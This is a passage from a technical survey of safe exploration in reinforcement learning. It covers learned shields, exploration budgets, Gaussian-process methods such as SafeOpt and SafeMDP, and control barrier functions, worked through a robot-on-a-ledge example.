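Waga and colleagues' shield assumes that the agent's action and the environment's move together determine the outcome, and it blocks an action if any observed move by the environment leads to a violation. If the model records a slip as a move by the environment, the shield would close the ledge after the first fall, whatever the slip rate. That fall would come after an average of 50 crossings at a slip rate of 0.02 and about three at 0.3. Closing the ledge limits the harm, but it also stops the robot from using a ledge whose risk is well within its tolerance.

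In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues keep the probabilities in the learned model. The algorithm they use, IOAlergia, merges histories whose later observations are not statistically different, and produces an MDP. A shield built from this MDP could let a robot cross a ledge with a slip rate of 0.02. But the initial shield allows every action for the first 1,000 episodes, so a robot that crossed a ledge with a slip rate of 0.3 once per episode would fall about 300 times before the first update.

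They ran 30,000 training episodes in each of 24 slippery grids with pits, covering three shapes in eight sizes, and repeated every experiment 30 times. For two of the shapes, the shield made hardly any difference in the three smallest grids, but it reduced falls and sped up learning in the larger ones. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000. In the third shape, where the pits were farther from the best paths, the shield had almost no effect at any size.

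The shield helped most when the learned model was much smaller than the grid. The model recorded only the terrain and any neighbouring pits, so a fall in one spot was evidence about every spot that looked the same. But early in training on the zigzag grids, the agents fell into pits in nearly every episode, with or without a shield. The shield reduced violations mainly by shortening this period.

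Both methods need some violations because they start with no record of which actions lead to harm. A designer can make these violations less harmful by building the shield to avoid an early warning sign of an accident. In the racing task, Waga and colleagues counted a safety violation when the car spun off the road indefinitely. They built the shield to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps, which often happens before a spin, so the shield could learn from near misses. This fails if serious accidents happen without the warning sign, so the designer should check how many did.

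### A separate allowance for experiments

A designer can also decide in advance how much risk to allow for learning. The robot could take the ledge on one trip in twenty, chosen at random, and stay within the earlier limit of 0.05 falls per trip on average, even if every step onto the ledge led to a fall. The table compares this with the other methods. The "stopping rule" closes the ledge once the lower bound on its slip rate passes 0.05.

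| How the robot gets onto the ledge | Visits needed for 243 trials | Average falls if the slip rate is 0.02 | Average falls if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration on 5% of steps | 19,440 | 4.9 | 73 |
| The same, with the stopping rule | 19,440 | 4.9 | About 10 |
| One trip in twenty, with the stopping rule | 4,860 | 4.9 | About 10 |
| Optimistic shield | 243 | 4.9 | About 10 |
| Open until the first fall | Usually closes first | 1 | 1 |

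A faster schedule makes the falls happen sooner but doesn't add to them. Only the stopping rule reduces them, and if it ends the trials too soon, the shield never opens the ledge. With a total allowance of three falls and a slip rate of 0.02, the robot would make about 150 crossings on average, far short of the usual 900. Before the first trial, the designer should therefore estimate how many falls it will take to open the ledge, and not begin if that number exceeds the allowance.

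Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, track such an allowance within each episode. Their method, SOOPER, has a cautious policy that keeps the expected cost of an episode below a limit. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

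Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.05, and the cautious policy's worst-case cost is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the agent can use the remaining 0.04 on actions that the cautious policy would avoid. An untried ledge, with a worst-case cost near 1, still fails the check. SOOPER addresses this by assuming that the environment changes smoothly, so nearby experience lowers the worst-case estimate, and by rewarding the agent for visiting places where its model is uncertain. Under these and other regularity assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the limit with high probability and that the set of safe policies gradually expands.

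Some exploration budgets limit extra cost rather than risk. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) describes a planner with a separate budget for experiments, which caps the predicted extra cost of gathering information, such as the cost of a detour. The real cost may be higher. Each chosen plan must still pass the safety check first, so raising the budget would not open the ledge.

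### Simulators and supervised trials

Simulated crossings are harmless, but the shield can use them to open the real ledge only if the designer can bound the simulator's error. Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on the gap between simulated and real behaviour. If the simulator gives a slip rate of 0.02 and the real rate can differ by at most 0.02, the upper bound is 0.04 and the shield can open the ledge. If the gap may be as large as 0.1, the upper bound is 0.12 and the ledge stays closed. Simulating more crossings doesn't shrink the gap. If a real result falls outside the assumed range, the bound is wrong and the designer should close every action that depends on it.

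A supervised trial keeps the real ledge but removes the consequences of a fall. The robot might cross on a safety rope, so that the 18 falls expected in 900 crossings do no damage. The main risk is that the rope steadies the robot and makes the ledge look safer than it is. If the slip rate rose as the rope was slackened in stages, that would show the rope had been steadying the robot.

A person can also do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, temporarily hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from exploring. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Data collection can still stall if the mentor also avoids the ledge, so the designer should check that supervised episodes raise the counts of the disputed actions.

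### Evidence from similar places

The stall proof assumed that only crossing the ledge could narrow the ledge's interval. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops that assumption. In its example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before walking between two tall buildings. The designer gives the agent a list of matching outcomes, such as a step forward on either rope, and a limit Δ on the sum of the differences between their probabilities.

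Suppose the robot has a practice ledge just above soft ground, and Δ is 0.02. With only two outcomes, the slip rates on the two ledges can differ by at most 0.01. Once the upper bound for the practice ledge falls to 0.04, the bound for the real ledge is 0.05 and the shield opens the real ledge. At the corrected error level, this takes 306 practice crossings without a slip, 63 more than would be needed on the real ledge, but none of them is dangerous.

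Roderick and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the agent must never take a dangerous action during the whole run. They prove that the agent achieves this with high probability and still learns a near-optimal safe policy, if several conditions hold:

- The agent starts with a set of safe actions that lets it move around freely without getting stuck.
- It can get from any safe state to any other in a reasonable time.
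- Every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability τ.
- For each safe action just outside its current safe set, and each new action on some way back, the agent already has a similar action inside the set, with Δ at most τ/4.

The last condition keeps the safe set growing. Without it, Roderick and colleagues say, the agent may become unable to expand the set and then act suboptimally for ever. The limit of τ/4 ensures that any outcome possible in the new place also has a substantial probability in the familiar one, so the agent can discover it by practising there. The limit is strict. If τ is 0.02, the slip rates of two ledges can differ by at most 0.0025.

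In two simulated environments, the researchers' agent never reached an unsafe state. Agents that used the same analogies but explored at random reached an average of 915 unsafe states in one environment and 768 in the other. The new agent also saved time by exploring only where the results could help certify its planned route. The researchers supplied the analogies, so the experiments don't test the effect of a false one.

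The main risk of this method is a false analogy. For example, the practice ledge may be sheltered from the wind, and no amount of practice there would reveal the difference. Once the shield opens the real ledge, the designer should keep the real ledge's counts separate for a while. If the real slip rate differs from the practice rate by more than Δ allows, the shield must stop sharing evidence between the two ledges and recompute every bound that used the shared evidence.

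### Exploring next to what is known

An agent can also expand its safe region from the edge by assuming that neighbouring states carry similar risks. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, in which the agent moves only between states that confidence bounds certify as safe. As the agent gathers data, the bounds tighten and more states qualify. With high probability, every state it visits is safe.

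The paper also proves that the exploration phase ends after a finite number of steps, and that the agent then follows a policy close to the best one within the safe space. In a simulated grid, the method performed as well as an earlier algorithm, SNO-MDP, and enlarged the safe region faster with much less computation.

An agent can finish exploring without having reached every safe place. If dangerous ground separates two safe areas, an agent that expands only through certified states never gets across, even if the far side holds the best reward. The certified region may also stop growing before it reaches a real danger if the assumed limit on how fast risk changes is too high, and the agent may enter a dangerous state if the limit is too low. A designer should therefore compare the assumed limit with measured differences in risk between neighbouring states. When the region stops growing,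 the designer should list the disputed actions along its edge and decide whether any of them justifies a supervised trial.

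## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

An agent that expands its safe region from the edge needs a rule for how much it can infer from one safe trial about an untried action nearby. A Gaussian process (GP) provides this rule. It is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, with uncertainty growing with distance from the data. To use a GP this way, the designer needs a safety margin that a sensor can measure, such as the clearance from a wall. The measurement shows how close the robot came to falling during a safe crossing, which a count of falls can't show.

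### One measurement and its neighbours

Suppose the robot can cross the ledge at any speed, and a sensor in its feet measures its grip margin, which must stay above 0. The designer knows that 20 cm/s is safe and wants the robot to go faster.

The designer first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) for how closely the margins at speeds x and x′ should be related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

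where the length scale ℓ is the change in speed over which the margin can change substantially. Before any data arrive, the GP predicts a margin of 0 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1. After measurements y with noise variance s², the posterior mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K holds the kernel values between the measured speeds, k(x) holds those between x and each measured speed, and I is the identity matrix. After one noise-free measurement y, the mean is k·y and the variance is 1 − k². The variance depends on the speeds at which the robot took its measurements but not on the results.

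The GP's band at x runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and the robot may use speed x if the lower end is at least the threshold. The table uses ℓ = 10 cm/s, β = 2 and no noise. The robot first measures a margin of 2 at 20 cm/s, which allows speeds up to 28 cm/s. It then measures 1.8 at 28 cm/s, which allows speeds up to 35 cm/s.

| Speed (cm/s) | Mean ± standard deviation after the first crossing | Lower bound | Mean ± standard deviation after the second crossing | Lower bound |
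|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.45 ± 0.69 | 0.08 | 1.80 ± 0 | 1.80 |
| 32 | 0.97 ± 0.87 | −0.77 | 1.39 ± 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 35 | 0.65 ± 0.95 | −1.24 | 1.05 ± 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 36 | 0.56 ± 0.96 | −1.37 | 0.94 ± 0.58 | −0.23 |

Two crossings were enough to permit a whole range of speeds, while the earlier robust shield needed 243 clean crossings to permit one ledge. Most of that gain comes from the designer's choices of ℓ and β, which the two crossings did not test.

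### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a system without trying an unsafe one. Besides the kernel, SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between settings.

1. Start from a seed set of settings known to be safe.
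2. Compute the band at every setting and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier bands, so that no lower bound ever falls.
3. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound that stays above the threshold after subtracting L times the distance from x to x′.
4. List the expanders, the safe settings where a reading at the top of the band would certify at least one new setting.
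5. List the possible maximizers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
6. Try the expander or maximizer with the widest band, update the GP and return to step 2.

If the grip margin can fall by at most 0.25 for each extra cm/s, the first reading shows that another 8 cm/s is safe and the second adds another 7.2, which gives almost the same range as the table. After the first crossing, 28 cm/s is an expander because a margin equal to its upper bound of 2.8 would show that a further 11 cm/s is safe. The table uses only the confidence band, a variant that Sui and colleagues also allow.

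The SafeOpt theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and that after a finite number of rounds it finds a setting within ε of the best one it could have reached. Like other methods that expand only through certified steps, SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap. If the robot slips between 40 and 50 cm/s but walks well at 60, a search that starts below 40 never reaches 60.

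The proof requires a much wider band than people use in practice. Its half-width in round t is √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)) standard deviations, where B limits the function's complexity and γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about the function. In round ten, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the half-width is more than 300 standard deviations, so the robot would stay at 20 cm/s.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and very rarely chose an unsafe option, while an ordinary GP search soon chose one. In the spinal test, they fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations, and a designer without such data would have to guess the kernel.

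### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can try any safe setting next, but a robot has to travel between places and might enter one it can't leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that each action has a single, known outcome, but that the safety value of each state is unknown. By contrast, the designer of the shields in earlier sections knows which states are unsafe but not how likely each action is to lead there.

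SafeMDP computes lower bounds as SafeOpt does, then adds two checks. The agent must be able to reach a new state in one step from the current safe set, and to return to that set through states that pass the safety bound. Among the states that pass, the algorithm picks the expander with the widest band, travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. It stops when no expander has a band wider than ε.

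With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. It also finds every state that it could certify with measurements accurate to ε. This return requirement serves the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's, but is easier to check because the routes are known.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, which included a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. They set the safety limit at a slope of 25°, although the rover could climb slopes of up to 30°. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. When they removed the return check, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path onward. Without the safety bound, it crossed the crater's edge. Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored little.

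The theorem's safety guarantee did not apply to the rover, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2. They explain that this choice aims for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and useful, and a rover on Mars could not do this tuning by trial and error.

### Learning how the system moves

When the dynamics are unknown, the GP has to predict the next state. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues start with an approximate model from physics and use a GP to learn its errors. Their agent must stay in the region of attraction, the set of states from which its policy brings the system back to a goal. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had estimated such a region from experiments. The 2017 method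 also improves the policy.

The test uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step takes the ball lower, it can't leave the bowl and eventually settles at the bottom. For each state x on a fine grid, the algorithm computes the highest v that the next state could have within the GP's band. That value must be below v(x) by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points.

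The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest region that passes this test. It then collects data at an uncertain state and action from which the system stays inside the region, and repeats the search. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region lies within the true one after every update. In simulation, the algorithm learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall.

The designer must supply the Lyapunov function, a starting policy that works near the goal, and a GP whose band contains the true dynamics. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate for the first. The grid restricts the method to small systems, since 100 points per dimension means 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. (Control barrier functions use a related condition.)

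### A shield that checks for recovery

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, avoid the grid by checking only the path ahead of the agent. Their shield has a backup policy and an invariant set for that policy. Before each action, the shield:

1. predicts the next state if the agent takes its proposed action;
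2. predicts the N − 1 states after that if the backup policy then takes over;
3. draws an ellipsoid around each prediction to cover the GP's uncertainty, the disturbances and the sensor noise;
4. allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, and otherwise applies the backup policy.

A pole on a moving cart can lean further than the invariant set allows, provided the backup policy can still bring it back. If a later check fails, the backup policy carries out the recovery that the shield approved earlier.

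Each approval has a small error probability, and by the union bound, the probability of any error during a run is at most the sum of these. With an error probability of 10⁻⁴ per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.90. For an endless run, the designer can make the error probability smaller at each successive step so that the sum stays finite.

Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the mean and covariance of each prediction directly and treat the result as a normal distribution, because sampling possible futures would be slow. Certifying an error of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 samples without a failure for each check. In a timing test with a 20-step recovery, their method took 1.7 seconds, while sampling took 35.6 seconds with only 5,000 samples. The agent trains inside the GP model, where a crash does no harm, and uses the real system only under the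 shield.

They compared it with two kinds of baseline. DMPS, a form of model predictive shielding, uses the same recovery idea but is given the exact dynamics, so they removed disturbances and sensor noise when testing it. CPO and PPO-Lag limit only the expected cost of violations and have no backup policy. The table shows the average reward over five training runs, with the probability of staying safe in brackets.

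| Task | GP shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (1.00) | 65.1 (1.00) | 152.0 (0.98) | 171.0 (0.81) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.00) | 81.2 (1.00) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.00) | 20.2 (1.00) | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| Fourth obstacle course | 15.5 (1.00) | 11.3 (1.00) | 8.6 (0.92) | 33.4 (0.00) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

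The GP shield matched the safety of a method that knew the dynamics, and its rewards were similar except in the cart-pole task. The leads on the obstacle courses were smaller than the variation between runs. In the cart-pole task, staying safe reduced the agent's reward to about a fifth of what the unsafe methods earned.

These figures are from the end of training. Early on, the GP's uncertainty estimates were poor and the agent violated the safety requirement. The algorithm also fills its data store with random experience before the first shielded step. The theorem assumes a calibrated model from the start, so it doesn't cover the period when exploration is most dangerous.

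The small error probabilities also depend on the ellipsoids having the right size and shape. The test as printed takes their size from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For the cart-pole's four-dimensional state and an error of 10⁻⁵, the resulting ellipsoid extends 4.3 standard deviations and leaves out about 0.11% of the probability, instead of the intended 0.001%. That size is enough only when the constraint is a single flat boundary. The test also doesn't divide the error among the predicted steps. Correcting both problems for a 20-step recovery would take about 5.9 standard deviations.

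Goodall and Belardinelli used 5,000 samples to test whether predictions looked normally distributed. Most passed in the cart-pole task, but on the first obstacle course 13 of 21 failed, including all of the last nine. They consider the departures from normality small. Even passing the test would reveal little about an event with probability 10⁻⁵, because 5,000 samples contain such an event only about 5% of the time.

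### Where the backup policy comes from

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designer already has the backup policy and its invariant set, which brings back part of the circular problem. Their software computes the set by predicting where the backup policy can take the system, and this requires a model of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, they derived the backup policy from the simulator. Someone with a real robot and no simulator would need another source for the policy.

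The assumption is easiest to accept near a resting position. Engineers can often describe a pole close to upright with a simple model, even if that model fails at large angles. They can test the backup policy there by pushing the system to the edge of the claimed set and checking that it returns. The formal requirement is stricter, since the policy has to keep the system in that set for every possible disturbance and sensor error. Normally distributed sensor errors have no upper limit, so in practice the designer has to pick a cut-off and count the probability of larger errors as part of the risk.

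A small invariant set can make the shield safe but useless. The hopping robot had an 11-dimensional state, and the shield overrode the agent at every step. Its perfect score of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright, earned entirely by the backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli say that better backup policies may be essential for such systems, and suggest computing them during operation as future work. (Neural recovery policies, which an agent learns from data, are one attempt at this.)

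### From a learned model to a finite shield

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) needs no backup policy because it turns the GP into an interval MDP. It divides the state space into cells and uses the GP to predict where each action could take the system from anywhere in a cell. It then widens this prediction by the model's error and the noise to get lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving to each of the other cells.

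Their algorithm then removes every action that could raise the worst-case probability of a violation to a limit p, and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. It assumes the agent will take the riskiest actions the shield still allows. The limit therefore applies to the whole run, unlike the per-decision tolerance θ of earlier shields. With a limit just above 0.1, this shield would permit only the last of the four gambles in the chain.

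Reed and Lahijanian prove that the limit carries over to the real system from every state the algorithm certifies. They also claim that the shield keeps the largest possible set of safe policies, which conflicts with Macák and colleagues' result. In that two-state example, the algorithm would remove both fatal actions, although keeping one would still satisfy the limit.

In two dimensions, the shield took about 16 minutes to build, and none of a million simulated runs violated the requirement. Building a shield for a satellite with six state variables and 35 actions took 17 hours and 51,450 cells, only about six per dimension. The shield certified 59.6% of the cells when the requirement was to stay safe for the next two minutes. All 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits, while all the unshielded ones failed. When the requirement was to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe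 actions.

Reed and Lahijanian collected all their data before building the shield, including 125,000 simulated samples per action for the satellite. Their method therefore turns data about a continuous system into a shield, but does not cover how to collect that data safely.

### When the kernel is wrong

All these guarantees require the true function to lie inside the GP's band. The GP computes σ from the assumed kernel, so a wrong kernel can make the band too narrow without the calculation showing any error. In the speed example, the first crossing clears speeds up to 0.83ℓ above the seed speed. If the designer had chosen ℓ = 20 instead of 10, the robot could have tried 36 cm/s on its second crossing.

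Even with the right kernel, β depends on how complicated the function is, as measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions built from the kernel. The norm grows as the function bends more sharply than the kernel implies. After the first noise-free crossing, the exact worst case is β = √(B² − 4), where B now denotes an upper bound on the norm and 4 is the square of the reading. Setting β = 2 is therefore right only if the norm is at most 2.83. With B = 10, β would be 9.8 and the first crossing would clear only speeds up to 22 cm/s.

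As with a limit on the rate of change, data can show that a norm bound is too low but not that it is high enough. The smoothest function through both readings has a norm of 2.06, so any bound below that is too low.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, make this their main objection to SafeOpt. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation replaced the β from the proof with a guess such as 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee no longer holds. They also surveyed the known ways of describing the RKHS norm and found none that lets an engineer use what they know to put a number on it.

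To measure the consequences, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function.

| Algorithm | Runs with a violation | Worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
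| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Using the correct bound removed the violations, but setting a high bound as a precaution kept most runs from exploring. When the GP's length scale was four times the true one, roughly one run in ten broke the safety limit. The reported figures are inconsistent, however, because the average (12.57%) is higher than the worst case (9.43%).

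Fiedler and colleagues offer two replies. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes β from a modern bound that is narrow enough to use, but it still needs the norm. The second, LoSBO, doesn't use the GP to decide what is safe. It clears a new setting only if a measured margin stays above the threshold after subtracting the largest possible sensor error and L times the distance to the new setting. At the ledge, with L = 0.25 and an error of at most 0.1, a reading of 2 clears another 7.6 cm/s. The GP only chooses where to measure next, so a bad kernel wastes trials but doesn't cause harm.

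LoSBO's guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, if L and the error limit are right. An engineer can judge a claim like "the grip margin falls by at most 0.25 per cm/s" far more easily than a claim about an RKHS norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, so their experiments don't test what happens when L is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues also don't prove that LoSBO explores everything it safely could.

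*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. That is fair if the constant has to be estimated from data, but sometimes it is known from physics. The norm estimate still requires an assumption about which functions are likely. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on a numerical norm bound.

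The same objection applies to the methods that learn dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a calibrated band, and Goodall and Belardinelli fit their kernels to the agent's own data. Reed and Lahijanian use a norm bound for a kernel that contains a trained neural network, which makes the norm even harder to interpret. A designer can hold back some measurements and count how many fall outside the band. Too many misses show that the model is wrong, but few misses support the model only in the region the agent has already explored.

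### Compared with shields built from transition models

The safety proof of Waga and colleagues requires a finite model that includes everything the real system can do, and observing one unexpected transition is enough to show that the model is incomplete. A Gaussian process's smoothness assumption is harder to disprove, because the sharp drop that would disprove it may lie just beyond the explored region.

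| Method | What it learns | What the designer must supply | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield from counts | Transition probabilities | Unsafe states, and a transition graph or minimum probability | Number of states, and trials of each action |
| SafeOpt | Safety margin of each setting | Seed setting, kernel, norm bound, L | Grid of settings, impractical above about three dimensions |
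| SafeMDP | Safety value of each state | Exact dynamics, seed states, kernel, norm bound, L | Number of states |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Errors in a physical model | Lyapunov function, starting policy, calibrated GP | Grid of states |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Dynamics | Backup policy, invariant set, calibrated GP | Size of the invariant set, and GP computation above about 20 dimensions |
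| Reed and Lahijanian | Dynamics | Data collected in advance, kernel, norm bound | Number of cells |

Shields built from finite models handle a wider range of requirements than SafeOpt and SafeMDP, which guarantee only that a measured value stays above a threshold. Finite models can be used to specify rules about sequences of events and, when outcomes are random, to compute the probability of breaking them. SafeMDP's theorem no longer holds when actions have random outcomes, for example if a rover sometimes slides sideways.

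A GP's main advantage is that it can end the stall described in the previous section. The robot gathers evidence about a faster crossing by making a slightly slower one, so the shield can gradually allow higher speeds without an unsafe trial. This works for speeds, angles and loads because they can be changed in small steps. If the only choice is between the long path and the ledge, there is no intermediate action to try, and the designer must go back to counting crossings.

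## Control barrier functions with learned dynamics

Robots and vehicles often need a new command up to a hundred times a second, and each command is a number on a continuous scale rather than a choice from a short list. A control barrier function (CBF) turns a model of the dynamics, learned or not, into a limit on each command. It is a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an input only if

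rate of change of h ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is 0 and may not fall at all. If h starts at 10 and α is 1 per second, h is still at least 10e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

In many machines the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the input. The condition then has the form a·u ≥ b, with a and b computed from the current state. When the learner proposes u₀, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints:

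minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to a·u ≥ b.

If u₀ meets the constraint, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, with one constraint and no limit on the input, the smallest correction that meets the constraint gives u₀ + a(b − a·u₀)/‖a‖².

### A car and a wall

A car is d metres from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, and the input u is its commanded acceleration. The distance d cannot serve as the barrier on its own, because it changes at the rate −v, which the command does not affect directly. Applying the condition to d with α = 0.5 gives −v ≥ −0.5d, or d − 2v ≥ 0. This suggests the barrier h = d − 2v, which keeps the wall at least two seconds away. (A high-order CBF repeats this step until the input appears.)

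The new h changes at the rate −v − 2u. With α = 1, the condition becomes

u ≤ (d − 3v)/2.

Now suppose the car's real acceleration is u + w, where w is an unknown error between −2 and 2 m/s². The worst case is w = 2 m/s², so the filter subtracts 2 m/s² from the limit. The table shows the highest command it allows at 10 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | h | Exact model | Error up to 2 m/s² | Error up to 0.5 m/s² |
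|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 30 m | 10 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 24 m | 4 | −3 | −5 | −3.5 |
| 20 m | 0 | −5 | −7 | −5.5 |

The margin can shrink while the car is still far away. Suppose w is constant and the accelerometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s². If the measured acceleration is 0.6 m/s² above the commanded value in one reading, w is between 0.1 and 1.1. If the two are equal in the next reading, w is between −0.5 and 0.5. Together, the readings put w between 0.1 and 0.5, so the filter can use the last column. As with the train's brakes, new data change a number in a formula, so there is no need to synthesize a new shield.

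If the strongest braking command is −6 m/s², the filter has no solution at 20 m with the wide margin, because it needs −7.

### Estimating unknown parameters

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, adjust an estimate of the unknown parameters during the run. For the car, the filter treats an estimate ŵ as if it were w, and an update rule raises ŵ at the rate 2γ, where γ is the adaptation gain. The proof follows the quantity

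H = h − (w − ŵ)²/2γ.

Differentiating H cancels the unknown w and leaves −v − 2(u + ŵ). If the filter keeps this at or above zero, H never falls. Since h is at least as large as H, the car stays safe if H starts at or above zero. With an initial error of up to 2 m/s², this requires γ ≥ 2/h initially, so a car that starts nearer the edge must adapt faster.

This rule uses no accelerometer readings, and ŵ need not approach w. It also lacks the term −αh, so a car at 10 m/s would have to brake at 5 m/s² even a kilometre from the wall. Putting the term back does not work, as Taylor and Ames show with a one-dimensional example in which the state settles into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the safe set. They instead make the barrier constant away from the edge of the safe set, so that the strict rule applies only near the edge. In a cruise-control simulation whose friction estimates started at ten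 times the true values, the adaptive filter kept an otherwise unsafe controller safe.

*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that with that repair, the constraint can switch on and off rapidly where the flat part begins, which makes the input chatter. The paper's version restores the term −αh but first subtracts a reserve of ϑ²/2γ from h, where ϑ is the largest possible error in the estimate. If w and ŵ both lie between −2 and 2, then ϑ is 4, and with γ = 1 the reserve is 8 m. Once the readings have confined both to between 0.1 and 0.5, ϑ is 0.4 and the reserve is 8 cm.

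The system can use up part of this reserve while the estimate is wrong. Lopez and colleagues state in their theorem that it never does, but they prove only that the system stays in the original safe set, which is still the result a designer needs.

The filter was tested on a simulated aircraft pulling up into a half loop, with a pitch-rate limit of 50° per second. With bounds that tightened during the flight, the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted rate, and the ranges for its two unknown parameters shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%. In a gentler manoeuvre they shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion provided less information. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) links the accuracy of the estimate directly to the safety margin, and its safety proof does not require the motion to be informative. Its tests, which include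 a drone passing through a narrow gate, are all simulations.

### Learning the remaining error

Those methods require the form of the error to be known, such as a constant force or a friction coefficient. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process (GP) to learn the dynamics that a rough model leaves out. Its filter works in discrete steps and requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next, even in the worst case within the GP's confidence band. As data arrive, the band narrows and the filter allows more actions.

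The filter corrects the actions proposed by an ordinary reinforcement learner. Cheng and colleagues train a small neural network to imitate past corrections and add its output to the learner's next proposal, so that the learner doesn't keep improving a policy that the filter constantly overrides. In a pendulum task, the filter corrected the first policy at the edge of the safe region, but it no longer had to intervene by the end of training.

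The pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the model's values for its mass and length were both 40% too high. The filtered learners never left the safe region, while the same algorithms without the filter left it by a wide margin. In a second simulation, the agent drove the fourth of five cars and had to keep 2 m from its neighbours. It always kept this distance with the filter, but almost every unfiltered trial ended in a collision, even late in training.

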